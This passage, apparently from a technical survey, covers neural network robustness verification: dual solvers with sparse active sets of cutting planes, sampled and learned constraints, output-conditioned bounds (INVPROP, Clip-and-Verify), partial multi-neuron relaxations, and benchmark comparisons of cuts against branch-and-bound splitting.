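The slopes and multipliers also affect each other. At β = 1.5, the outputs in the example have a negative coefficient in the maximisation, so the bound depends on the lower slopes. If both slopes equal α, the bound is 3 − α, which gives the exact value of 2 at α = 1 but a looser 2.5 at α = 0.5. A good multiplier can therefore give a loose bound until gradient descent improves the slopes.

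### A small working set from a huge family

GCP-CROWN's verifier has to be supplied with cuts. For the inequalities that relate one neuron to all its inputs, the difficulty is instead their number. A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of them, so the dual problem has 2ⁿ multipliers per neuron. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, keep nearly all of these multipliers at zero. Their solver, Active Set, stores only the inequalities in a small working set.

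Their dual attaches multipliers to the constraints that link variables and keeps only a separate interval for each variable, apart from the set of allowed inputs. The remaining problem is linear, so its minimum is easy to find: every hidden variable goes to one end of its interval, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The solver then proceeds like this:

1. Optimise the multipliers of the triangle constraints alone, for 500 iterations in the main experiments.
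2. Find the point that minimises the current dual expression.
3. For each neuron, find the inequality in the family that this point violates most, and add it to the working set with a multiplier of zero.
4. Move each multiplier in the working set according to how much the current point violates its constraint, and set negative multipliers to zero. Recompute the point after every move.
5. After a fixed number of iterations, return to step 3.

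Step 3 uses the fact that the slope of the dual bound with respect to a multiplier equals the violation of its constraint at the current point, even for constraints outside the working set. Increasing the multiplier of the most violated inequality therefore raises the bound fastest at first. De Palma and colleagues find this inequality with Anderson and colleagues' method for the 0-or-1 encoding, which takes linear time and works without listing every inequality in the family.

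A linear-program solver would look for violated inequalities at the optimum of the current relaxation. The point in step 2 generally isn't that optimum, even when the multipliers have converged, so the two methods may choose different inequalities. De Palma and colleagues therefore saw no theoretical reason to wait for convergence before adding more. Their solver added two inequalities per neuron every 450 iterations, up to seven. Intervals of 300 and 600 iterations gave similar bounds, and adding inequalities earlier tended to help.

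The choice of inequality matters much more than the timing. When De Palma and colleagues drew inequalities at random from the family, the bounds were only marginally better than those from the triangles. Choosing the most violated inequalities improved the bounds significantly with the same solver. Most inequalities in such a large family are slack near the point that determines the bound, so their multipliers stay at zero.

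### Speed and tightness against a general solver

De Palma and colleagues compared Active Set with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, at a radius of 5/255. They computed margins against all nine other classes for the first 2,567 test images. Gurobi ran on four CPU cores, and the dual solvers ran on one GPU.

On the triangle relaxation alone, dual solvers came close to Gurobi's bounds in about a tenth of the time. To get tighter bounds, Gurobi solved the linear program, added the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solved it again. After 600 iterations, Active Set produced better bounds on average than Gurobi did this way, in about a twentieth of the time. Running Active Set for 1,050 or 1,650 iterations improved the bounds further. These runs took about two and four times as long as 600 iterations, respectively, but still much less time than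 Gurobi.

Active Set gave better bounds than Gurobi because it could use more inequalities. De Palma and colleagues limited Gurobi to one per neuron because solving the linear program repeatedly took so long. With identical constraints, Active Set could not have beaten Gurobi, since no dual bound can be better than the program's exact optimum. Active Set also gave better bounds in less time on the CPU, so the GPU doesn't explain the whole difference in speed.

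The gains were smaller on other networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, Active Set still found tighter bounds than Gurobi in a fraction of the time, but by a smaller average margin. On an MNIST network trained on relaxed bounds, it needed 2,500 iterations to match the relative improvement it had reached in 600 on CIFAR-10. The new inequalities also improved Gurobi's bounds less on the MNIST network, so the relaxation itself offered less improvement there.

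Extra constraints make each iteration slower. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the work, 80 iterations of Active Set took about as long as 850 iterations on the triangles alone, but gave markedly better bounds.

### Memory per inequality

Active Set needs a multiplier and a mask for each inequality. The mask is a list of zeros and ones that shows which of the neuron's inputs belong to the set I. One inequality for every neuron takes as many mask entries as the network has connections between neurons, which is about 330,000 on the smallest network that De Palma and colleagues used in branch and bound. The solver processed 300 cases at once on that network, and each case has its own working set, so one more inequality per neuron adds about 100 million mask entries.

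Convolutional layers normally apply the same few weights at every position in an image, but the masks differ from position to position, so these layers need special treatment. Writing the layer out as a full matrix would work but take a lot of memory and arithmetic. In the first set of experiments, a custom implementation reduced both by a factor of 16 to 64, depending on the layer.

De Palma and colleagues also built a solver called Saddle Point, whose memory use does not grow with the number of inequalities. The dual bound depends on the multipliers only through a few sums for each neuron. At each step, the solver moves all of a neuron's multipliers part of the way towards a target at which only the most violated inequality has a positive multiplier. Updating the sums then requires only one new term, so the solver never has to store the individual multipliers.

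Saddle Point limits the sum of each neuron's multipliers to make such targets possible. If the limit is too low, the bound is still sound but looser than it could be. With few iterations, Saddle Point was rarely better than the triangle solver. With more iterations, its bounds were nearly as tight as Active Set's, and running a few Active Set iterations first gave tighter average bounds than Active Set alone in the same time.

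### How many iterations are worth running

A verifier computes thousands of bounds during branch and bound, so taking longer on each one leaves time for fewer. De Palma and colleagues tested this trade-off on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 true robustness properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. Each cell gives the average time in seconds, the average number of cases, and the percentage of properties that ran out of time.

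| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles only | 827; 68,582; 19% | 534; 35,877; 12% | 253; 9,347; 4% |
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 415; 10,449; 7% | 163; 2,402; 3% | 200; 2,710; 2% |
| Active Set, 600 iterations | 360; 4,806; 6% | 181; 1,404; 3% | 148; 1,062; 1% |
| Active Set, 1,650 iterations | 463; 7,485; 6% | 286; 1,635; 3% | 251; 1,119; 1% |
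| Gurobi, one inequality per neuron | 949; 1,572; 15% | 762; 514; 6% | 800; 392; 2% |

Running 100 iterations on the tighter relaxation roughly halved the average verification time on the base network and cut it by more than two-thirds on the wide one. Increasing this to 600 helped on the base and deep networks but not on the wide one. Verification was slower at 1,650 iterations than at 600 on all three networks. Gurobi examined the fewest cases and took the longest, but its counts are low partly because it timed out on more properties than Active Set did.

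The verifiers in the Active Set and Gurobi rows use the tighter method only where it seems worthwhile. They estimate how much it raises the bound compared with an average split. If it gains as much as three splits, it should shrink the remaining tree by a factor of about 2³ = 8, so the verifier uses it when it takes less than eight times as long as the triangle solver. This rule may explain why 1,650 iterations led to more cases than 600, because a slower method is used less often and the triangle solver then handles more of the tree.

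## How can the constraints themselves be sampled or learned?

A verifier can find a cut c·v ≤ d by choosing the direction c and then finding the offset d. It can choose the direction in any way, even at random, because a bad direction only wastes computing time. But the verifier must prove that the offset is valid, because if c·v exceeds d for some true computation of the network, the cut excludes that computation and the verifier may certify a network that isn't robust.

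The best offset for a direction is the maximum of c·v over the reachable set. A larger offset is still sound but gives a looser constraint, while a smaller one is unsound. Finding the best offset is in general as hard as verification, because computing the worst margin is the same problem for one particular direction. A practical method therefore needs directions for which a fast calculation comes close to the best offset.

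### Offsets from sampled runs

Running the network on sample inputs and taking the largest value of the constraint's left side estimates the best offset from below. In the two-neuron example, y1 + y2 − x1 equals max(|x1|, |x2|), so the best offset is 1. For 100 random inputs drawn uniformly from the box, the largest value averages 200/201, or about 0.995. A constraint with this offset holds on 99% of the box but fails at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. More samples reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

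The error can be much larger when there are many inputs. The sum of 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, can reach 100, but a thousand random samples will rarely give a sum above 25. A gradient-based attack would get closer, but it can also miss the maximum of a ReLU network.

Some methods accept a small error and bound it statistically. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised decision trees to learn which input regions satisfy an output property, with high-confidence guarantees. Such a guarantee can't replace a sound offset in a robustness certificate, because every adversarial example might lie in the small share of inputs where the constraint fails.

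A proof step can make a sampled offset sound if we know how fast the expression can change. In the example, max(|x1|, |x2|) never changes by more than the larger of the changes in x1 and x2. If we divide the box into 400 squares with sides of 0.1 and evaluate the expression at each centre, the largest value is 0.95. Every point is within 0.05 of its square's centre in each coordinate, so 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 is a sound offset.

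*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of correction to certify networks against rotations and similar changes to an image. It fits a line to each pixel's value at sampled angles, then shifts the line so that it is also a valid bound at every angle in between. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits several linear pieces instead of one line. Sampling works here because a rotation has only one angle to vary. If every pixel in a 784-pixel MNIST image could change, a grid with 20 steps per pixel would have 20⁷⁸⁴ cells, too many to sample.

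*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) finds linear bounds for activation functions that have no hand-made ones. It gets candidate coefficients by sampling and solving a linear program, then estimates the offset with a local search. To prove the bound, a solver for nonlinear formulas checks it over the whole interval, and the method adjusts the offset if the check fails. This typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of bounds, but each function has only one or two inputs. A constraint on several ReLUs deep in a network depends on all the network's inputs, so checking it this way would be much harder.

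### When a sound offset changes nothing

A relaxation gives an offset at or above the best one. For y1 + y2 − x1, the linear program with triangles gives an offset of 2. Adding the constraint y1 + y2 − x1 ≤ 2 does not tighten that program, because summing the inequalities for the two triangles' upper edges already gives the same constraint.

For any direction c, if d is the maximum of c·v over all points the linear program allows, then those points already satisfy c·v ≤ d, so adding this constraint removes none of them. Gradient descent on the multipliers of the same program gives an offset at least as large, so the resulting constraint is also redundant.

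A constraint removes points only if its offset is derived from a fact that the linear program leaves out. Such facts include that each ReLU is either active or inactive, and that the variables recording these states must be 0 or 1 (integrality). For instance, if a1 and a2 are two of these variables and the relaxation implies a1 + a2 ≤ 1.5, integrality tightens the bound to a1 + a2 ≤ 1. Zhang and colleagues switch off branching in the MIP solver that supplies their cuts, because the solver can often produce good cuts quickly even when it can't verify the network. The verifier can also use a known condition on the output.

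A redundant offset can still help if the verifier uses it to tighten a later relaxation. For the third neuron introduced earlier, with z3 = y1 + y2 − 1, the linear program for the first two neurons already implies z3 ≤ 2. But if the verifier built the third neuron's triangle with the interval bound of 3, it can rebuild the triangle with 2. The new upper edge is not redundant, because deriving it uses y3 = ReLU(z3).

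### Splitting a direction by ReLU state

To improve the offset of 2 for y1 + y2 − x1, we can fix the states of the two neurons and bound each combination separately:

| First neuron | Second neuron | y1 + y2 − x1 becomes | Maximum over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | x2 | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −x2 | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | −x1 | 1 |

Every true computation belongs to one of these cases, so the largest of the four bounds is a sound offset. The result is y1 + y2 − x1 ≤ 1, the same joint cut that k-ReLU finds by computing a convex hull. For a group of k neurons, each direction needs up to 2ᵏ bounds.

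These four bounds use the whole box, although each case allows only part of it. That works for this direction but not for its opposite, x1 − y1 − y2, whose true maximum is 0. Over the whole box, each case gives a bound of 1, while the triangles give 0 without any splitting. The cases give 0 only if the verifier restricts each one to the inputs it allows. For example, both neurons are active only when x1 ≥ |x2|, so −x1 can't be positive there. Multipliers like those of β-CROWN can include these restrictions. A verifier can also compute the offset with and without splitting and keep the smaller one, since both are sound.

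### Using a condition on the output

A verifier can prove robustness by contradiction. It first assumes that some allowed input breaks the property. The margin at that input must then be zero or negative, and the verifier can use this as an extra constraint when it bounds the neurons. If no input can satisfy all the constraints, the network is robust.

In the two-neuron example with a threshold of 2.5, an input that breaks the property must have y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5. The triangles give y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + x1, so x1 must be at least 0.5. With x1 between 0.5 and 1, both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The upper edge of each redrawn triangle is y ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and adding the two gives

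y1 + y2 ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This contradicts y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5, so the network is robust. The proof needed neither a joint constraint nor a split.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, automate this reasoning in an algorithm called INVPROP. For a direction c on the inputs, it looks for the smallest value of c·x among inputs that satisfy the output condition. It adds the condition to the objective with a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and uses gradient ascent to improve the bound. To find the lower limit on x1 in the example, it would minimise

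x1 + γ(2.5 − y1 − y2)

over the triangles, which gives the smaller of −1 + 1.5γ and 1 − 0.5γ. At γ = 0 this is −1, the ordinary limit of the box, and at γ = 1 it reaches its highest value, 0.5. As with the multipliers for cuts, every γ ≥ 0 gives a sound limit.

INVPROP applies the same method to the bounds l and u of every neuron. Ordinary bound propagation computes these bounds from the first layer to the last, because each layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers. With an output condition, they can also depend on later layers, so INVPROP passes over the layers repeatedly. Once the bounds are tight, the verifier can reuse them for any number of input directions.

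The resulting constraints are guaranteed to hold only for inputs that satisfy the output condition, so they are not cuts in the usual sense. In the example, x1 ≥ 0.5 is false for most of the box. A verifier that derives such a constraint while ruling out one rival class can't reuse it for another.

INVPROP improved on earlier work most clearly in a control problem with a two-dimensional state, where the task was to find all states from which a neural controller would hit an obstacle ten steps later. Using 40 evenly spaced directions, INVPROP took 18 seconds to find a region 1.46 times as large as the true one. The earlier method took 43 seconds to find a region about 4,000 times as large as the true one. Choosing directions is easy in two dimensions, since 40 evenly spaced lines around a circle enclose 0.2% more area than the circle itself. Kotha and colleagues leave this choice to the application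 and expect INVPROP to work best with a plain box in higher dimensions.

The gains in robustness verification were smaller. On 200 problems from four MNIST networks, adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number verified from 149 to 154, and the average time fell on three of the networks. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, it raised the number verified from 48 to 54 of the 116 problems that weren't immediately easy. For this network, Kotha and colleagues used the output condition only on the last two intermediate layers, because the computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

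*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to use the same information. In the example, bound propagation has already shown that the margin is at least 0.5 − x1, so any input that breaks the property has x1 ≥ 0.5. A simple formula shrinks the box to match, without gradient steps. The verifier then evaluates each neuron's stored linear bounds over the smaller box. This takes 0.3 seconds per case in one of the paper's examples, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass. A more precise version optimises the bounds of selected neurons directly.

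Tighter bounds don't always save time. On one competition benchmark, the more precise version reduced the number of cases in the search from 142 million to 5.3 million and the running time from 115 to 84 seconds. On another, it halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Shrinking only the box removed fewer cases on that second benchmark but reduced the time to 1,194 seconds.

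### Joint constraints for a few neurons

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, combine gradient-optimised offsets with splitting by state. They build joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time, and call the method PMNR. It works as follows:

1. Compute bounds for every neuron with DeepPoly.
2. Score each unstable neuron. For each of the neuron's states, bound propagation gives linear bounds on the network's output in terms of the neuron's pre-activation. The score is the average range of these bounds after combining the states, so a high score suggests that the output bound depends strongly on this neuron.
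3. Choose the layer with the highest total score, and take its two or three highest-scoring neurons.
4. For each chosen neuron, form the expression y − sz, where s is the slope of its upper or lower line. Multiply these expressions by −1, 0 or 1 and add them to get the directions.
5. Find an offset for each direction by projected gradient descent on the multipliers. Constraints found earlier can help to tighten later ones.
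6. Repeat this for every combination of the neurons' states, and keep the weakest offset.
7. Add the constraints to linear programs that tighten the bounds throughout the network, and start again. The experiments allowed up to ten rounds.

At least two coefficients in step 4 must be nonzero, since otherwise the constraint would involve only one neuron. This leaves 4 sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Each pattern gives one direction with the upper slopes and one with the lower slopes. Three neurons therefore give 40 directions, each with up to eight state combinations, for a total of up to 320 optimisations.

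In the two-neuron example, both upper slopes are 1/2. Setting both coefficients to 1 gives y1 + y2 − (z1 + z2)/2, which equals y1 + y2 − x1. The method's fixed list of directions therefore includes the one that gives the exact joint cut.

Shmuel and Katz illustrate their method on a small network in which two ReLUs have the pre-activations

z1 = p + q − r,  z2 = 2 − p + q − 5r,

where p, q and r are earlier neurons with values in [0, 2], [0, 5] and [0, 1]. The output is 26.1 − y1 − 3y2, and the task is to prove that it is never negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15, which it reaches at p = r = 0 and q = 5. There z1 = 5, but the triangle allows y1 = 5.25.

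One of the method's directions is (y1 − 7z1/8) + (y2 − 7z2/12), for which the triangles imply an offset of about 3.79. If we fix the neurons' states and use only the ranges of p, q and r, the bounds are 3.54 when both neurons are active, 3.04 when only the first is, 0.83 when only the second is, and 2.63 when neither is. The largest of these, 3.54, is therefore a sound offset. At the point where DeepPoly's bound was worst, the new constraint lowers the maximum of y1 + y2 from 12.25 to 12. This raises the lower bound on the output to 0.1, which completes the proof.

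Some of the constraints in this example are sound but redundant. For the direction (y1 − z1) + (y2 − z2), the triangles already imply an offset of 6, while PMNR found 20. A version of the method that builds constraints for nearly all neurons found 5. A verifier could discard redundant constraints by comparing each offset with the one that the triangles imply.

### Results for partial constraints

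Shmuel and Katz tested PMNR in Marabou, a verifier that searches by splitting cases. They used PMNR only for the first round of bound tightening, and later rounds used DeepPoly as usual. For each query, Marabou had 235 minutes to determine whether a small change to an MNIST image could alter an output by more than a set amount. The table gives the number of queries solved, including those where Marabou found a counterexample.

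| Activations | Hidden neurons | Queries | DeepPoly only | PMNR | Constraints for nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers | 500 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 layers | 800 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers | 392 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 511 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 586 | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 280 | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
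| Total | | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Shmuel and Katz give the baseline's total on the first four networks as 156 in their text but 174 in their table. The table is probably right, because 174 fits both the overall total of 202 and the 40% improvement they report for these networks.

PMNR solved 99 more queries than the baseline, but 65 of those were on the eight-layer LeakyReLU network. A LeakyReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. None of the networks uses only ReLUs, and the largest has 800 hidden neurons. Four of the networks had 36 queries each, all from a single image at four radii. The results therefore don't show how much PMNR would help on large ReLU networks.

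The joint constraints probably account for most of PMNR's gain, though some might come from its linear programs, which also use the output condition. To separate the two effects, Shmuel and Katz tested a similar method that solves linear programs without joint constraints. It solved 194 queries, fewer than DeepPoly alone.

The version with constraints for nearly all neurons did badly because it was slow. On the network with bilinear and softmax activations, it solved all 36 queries while PMNR solved 29, but it took an average of 6,485 seconds per solved query, compared with 54 for PMNR. These results don't show whether PMNR is better than PRIMA or k-ReLU, which build their constraints differently, and Shmuel and Katz leave that comparison to future work.

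Shmuel and Katz solved 301 queries when they used the scores in step 2 to pick a layer and its neurons, and 273 when they picked them at random. The scores helped only on the network with sign and max activations and the one with bilinear and softmax activations. Random selection did equally well on the other four. Extra rounds raised the total only from 298 to 301.

### Random and learned directions

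There is little evidence on whether random directions would make good cuts. Shmuel and Katz's random test varied the neurons but kept the same coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations* (2018) uses random directions to get a lower bound on the number of corners of a polytope, not to certify a network. It finds the corners furthest in each direction and counts the distinct ones.

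In the two-neuron example, the pairs (y1, y2) that the network can produce fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), while the linear program's worst point has y1 = y2 = 1.5. A constraint with a random direction in this plane and the best offset for that direction removes the worst point only if the direction's angle is between about 18° and 72°, which happens 15% of the time. Even a constraint that removes the point may not tighten the bound enough. Constraints at 30° and 60° together lower the maximum of y1 + y2 from 3 to 2.54, still above the threshold of 2.5, whereas a single constraint at 45° lowers it to 2. Useful directions are probably rarer in larger groups, and every direction that the verifier tries needs its own sound offset.

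A verifier could instead learn the direction by gradient ascent. If v̂ is the relaxation's worst point and d(c) is the best offset for direction c, the constraint's violation at v̂ is c·v̂ − d(c). Its gradient with respect to c is v̂ − v\*, where v\* is the reachable point that maximises c·v. At 30° in the example, v\* is (2, 0) and v̂ is (1.5, 1.5), so the gradient is (−0.5, 1.5), which turns the direction towards 45°. In practice, d(c) would have to come from a sound bound, and recomputing it after every step could be slow. De Palma and colleagues avoid this by choosing the most violated inequality from a family whose offsets are already known.

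Little evidence supports machine-learned cuts either. The general cuts in current verifiers seem to come from MIP solvers or from the branch-and-bound search, not from trained models. For example, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives them from cases that branch and bound has already proved.

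## Is it better to add constraints or to split into cases?

When the first bound is too loose, a verifier can add linear constraints, called cuts, or split the problem into cases. A cut can tighten the bounds for all the cases at once, but it makes every later bound slower to compute. Splitting on a neuron makes its relaxation exact and barely slows the computation of a bound, but it turns one case into two. The total time is the number of cases multiplied by the time per case, so cuts that make each bound three times slower save time only if they reduce the number of cases more than threefold.

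In the two-neuron example with a threshold of 2.5, splitting alone required computing five bounds. Adding the joint cut y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1 makes splitting unnecessary, but gradient descent with steps of 0.25 takes four passes to finish the proof, so the two methods take about the same amount of computation. The difference can be much greater in a larger network. If ten neurons must be split in every combination, there are 1,024 cases, and cuts that made those splits unnecessary would save time even if each bound took a hundred times as long to compute.

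### Dividing the input more finely

In *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020) study splitting without cuts. They divide the set of allowed inputs into parts, recompute l and u on each part, solve the triangle linear program there, and keep the worst result. For a network with one layer of ReLUs, they prove that the error of this bound is at most L·d, where d is the largest distance between two inputs in the same part and L is a constant. If one value of L works for every possible part, the error goes to zero as the parts shrink.

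In the two-neuron example, dividing the box into 4 equal squares lowers the bound on y1 + y2 from 3 to 2.5, and dividing it into 16 lowers it to 2.25. The true maximum is 2, so halving the sides of the squares halves the error but quadruples the number of linear programs. For an image with 784 pixels, halving every side of the input box would multiply the number of parts by 2⁷⁸⁴.

Splitting the input set where a ReLU changes state is more efficient. Anderson and colleagues show that with n neurons in one layer, at most 2ⁿ parts are needed to make the linear programs exact, regardless of the input dimension. In the example, three parts are enough.

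If the verifier can make only one split, Anderson and colleagues recommend splitting the neuron with the largest value of c·(−u·l)/(u − l), where c is the neuron's positive weight in the quantity being maximised. This value is the height of the neuron's triangle at z = 0 multiplied by its effect on the output. Splitting that neuron removes the largest term from an upper limit on the error, but reducing the limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. In the example, splitting the first neuron reduces the limit from 2 to 1, while the actual error stays at 1 because the bound in the active case is still 3. Their 2021 extension also points out that a poorly chosen partition may bring no improvement.

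The 2020 derivation of the limit assumed that the same input is optimal for both the relaxed problem and the true one. The 2021 version drops this assumption but gives a looser limit.

Anderson and colleagues tested their rule on a classifier of iris flowers with four inputs and three ReLUs. Splitting on the neuron it recommended certified all ten test inputs, while splitting on either of the other two certified none. The worst split gave the same bounds as no split. Splitting on any of the three raised the average time from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds, so the choice of neuron determined whether the extra time was useful. Results from such a small network are little evidence of how many splits a large one needs.

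### Solver cuts on oval20

Verifiers can combine the two methods. Zhang and colleagues used GCP-CROWN, which extends bound propagation with multipliers for general cuts, inside branch and bound. They tested it on oval20, a benchmark with 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks and a one-hour limit per property. Each cell gives the average time in seconds, the average number of cases, and the percentage of properties that timed out.

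| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, no cuts | 118.23; 208,018; 3% | 78.32; 116,913; 2% | 5.69; 41; 0% |
| MIP solver with α-CROWN's bounds | 335.50; 8,523; 3% | 203.87; 2,030; 0% | 76.90; 1,364; 0% |
| GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | 4.07; 2,581; 0% | 3.02; 2,095; 0% | 3.87; 111; 0% |

On the base network, GCP-CROWN took about 1.6 milliseconds per case, compared with about 0.6 for β-CROWN. But GCP-CROWN needed 81 times fewer cases, so its average time was lower by a factor of 29. The MIP solver also needed relatively few cases, but took about 39 milliseconds for each.

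The factor of 29 exaggerates the gain on a typical property. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so β-CROWN's three timeouts account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average. Its other 97 properties took an average of about 10.5 seconds. The cuts mainly helped on the few properties where splitting alone timed out. On the deep network, where β-CROWN never timed out, GCP-CROWN was only slightly faster and examined more cases. Many of the baseline results come from earlier papers, so differences in hardware may have affected the times.

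Zhang and colleagues also changed the search order. Most verifiers start with the cases that have the worst bounds, but when there are too many cases to process at once, theirs starts with those closest to being proved. The MIP solver produces cuts gradually, so this order leaves the hard cases until stronger cuts are available. If the verifier split the hard cases first, it could create a huge number of subcases before those cuts arrived.

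### How much the cuts do on their own

On a second benchmark, oval21, the solver's cuts removed the need for splitting on only 4 of the 39 margins that α-CROWN could not prove directly. The benchmark has 30 images with nine rival classes each, which gives 270 margins in total. On the 39 it could not prove, α-CROWN's average lower bound was −2.54. The cuts raised the bound by 0.51 on average, about a fifth of the distance to zero, with improvements ranging from 0.04 to 1.54.

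The effect on the whole search was much larger. With 720 seconds per image, the version of α,β-CROWN from the 2021 verification competition certified 11 images, and GCP-CROWN certified 23. This is probably because the cuts apply to every case, so a modest improvement can finish many branches earlier. Zhang and colleagues report GCP-CROWN's 23 in their table but give 22 in their text. The table is probably right, because its 23 certified images and four timeouts add up to the 27 images that an attack failed to break.

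The MIP solver alone certified 15 images on oval21, four more than any tool in the 2021 competition. But on a benchmark of residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, it verified only 46 of 72 properties, compared with 58 for the 2021 version of α,β-CROWN and 63 for GCP-CROWN. Good cuts therefore helped most when combined with a fast bounding method.

### Certified accuracy on seven networks

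Zhang and colleagues also tested GCP-CROWN on seven networks from earlier work on SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming. Most of these networks were trained to resist attacks. The radius is 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the six CIFAR-10 networks, and each network is tested on 200 images. The table gives the percentage of images certified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. The last column gives the accuracy under PGD, which no sound verifier can exceed.

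| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | GCP-CROWN | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 44.5 (135.9) | 70.5 (21.1) | – | 72.0 (19.9) | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 38.0 (343.6) | 46.5 (32.2) | – | 48.5 (57.8) | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 53.5 (43.8) | 54.0 (11.6) | – | 59.0 (21.5) | 63.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 41.5 (4.8) | 44.0 (5.8) | 42.5 (68.3) | 48.5 (9.8) | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0 (4.9) | 46.0 (5.6) | 46.0 (37.7) | 48.5 (5.7) | 49.5 |
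| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 37.5 (34.3) | 41.5 (49.6) | 35.0 (140.3) | 47.5 (29.2) | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5 (7.0) | 50.5 (5.9) | 49.0 (70.9) | 55.5 (12.4) | 57.5 |

GCP-CROWN certified more images than the other verifiers on all seven networks, but the extra time per added certificate varied widely. On CNN-B-Adv, it certified four more images than β-CROWN, a gain of two percentage points, and took 25.6 seconds longer on average. If the averages cover all 200 images, the extra time was 5,120 seconds, or about 21 minutes per added certificate. The same calculation gives 198 seconds for CNN-B-Adv-4 and 89 seconds for the CIFAR CNN-A-Adv network. On CNN-A-Mix, GCP-CROWN certified 12 more images than β-CROWN and took less time overall, because finishing a proof early avoids the time an unsuccessful search would have taken.

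GCP-CROWN had a time limit of 200 seconds per image, and MN-BaB had 600. The longer limit gave MN-BaB a better chance of certifying each image, but it also increased its average time, since it might spend all 600 seconds on an image it couldn't decide. The results for β-CROWN and PRIMA come from an earlier paper.

The verifier MN-BaB uses PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints inside branch and bound. Despite its longer time limit, it never certified more images than β-CROWN, which has no cuts, on the four networks where both have results. It certified at most one percentage point more images than PRIMA, and fewer on CNN-A-Mix. These runs don't isolate the effect of the constraints, because the verifiers differ in other ways and the developers of a competing tool ran the comparison.

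In the 2022 competition, MN-BaB verified 19 of 30 properties newly sampled from oval21, placing second. α,β-CROWN, which by then included GCP-CROWN, verified 25. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reran β-CROWN on the same sample with newer hardware, and β-CROWN verified 20. So on these benchmarks, the solver's more general cuts showed a clear advantage over fast splitting, but joint constraints within a layer did not.

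### Turning finished cases into constraints

MIP solvers are too slow to supply cuts for large networks. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, gets its constraints from the branch-and-bound search instead. Ordinary branch and bound discards a case once it has proved the property there, and keeps no information that could help with the other cases. BICCOS records which neuron states were enough for the proof.

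Suppose the verifier has refuted the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, meaning that no counterexample exists there. Any counterexample must then have at least one of these neurons active, so

a1 + a3 ≥ 1,

where a1 and a3 are the 0-or-1 variables for the neurons' states. (The paper calls these variables z, so it writes z1 + z3 ≥ 1.) For a refuted case with a set P of active neurons and a set N of inactive ones, the constraint is

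Σ_{i∈P} aᵢ − Σ_{i∈N} aᵢ ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. The left side equals |P| only when all the neurons have the states that define the refuted case. Changing any of them lowers it by at least 1.

Like the constraints that INVPROP derives from an output condition, these constraints hold only for the property being verified. Some allowed inputs may well make neurons 1 and 3 inactive, but excluding those inputs is sound because the verifier has already proved the property for them.

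#### Why the constraints need strengthening

A constraint derived this way doesn't help in the rest of its own search tree, because every other case there differs from the refuted one in at least one split and so already satisfies the constraint. For instance, if neuron 1 is active, a1 + a3 ≥ 1 holds whether or not neuron 3 is active.

BICCOS therefore tries to prove the refuted case again with fewer splits:

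1. Score each split by how much it raised the lower bound when the search added it.
2. Keep every split whose multiplier is positive. Drop the others if their scores are low. The experiments used the median as the cut-off.
3. Compute the bound again with only the remaining splits.
4. If the bound still proves the property, add the shorter constraint.

Constraints that involve fewer neurons are stronger. A constraint on k neurons excludes one in 2ᵏ combinations of states, so shortening it from ten neurons to five makes it exclude 32 times as many.

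In the two-neuron example, the verifier refutes the case where the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, which gives a1 ≤ a2. But the proof also works without fixing the first neuron. If only the second is inactive, the triangle for y1 still limits y1 + y2 to 2, which is below 2.5. The constraint therefore becomes a2 ≥ 1, so every counterexample must have the second neuron active.

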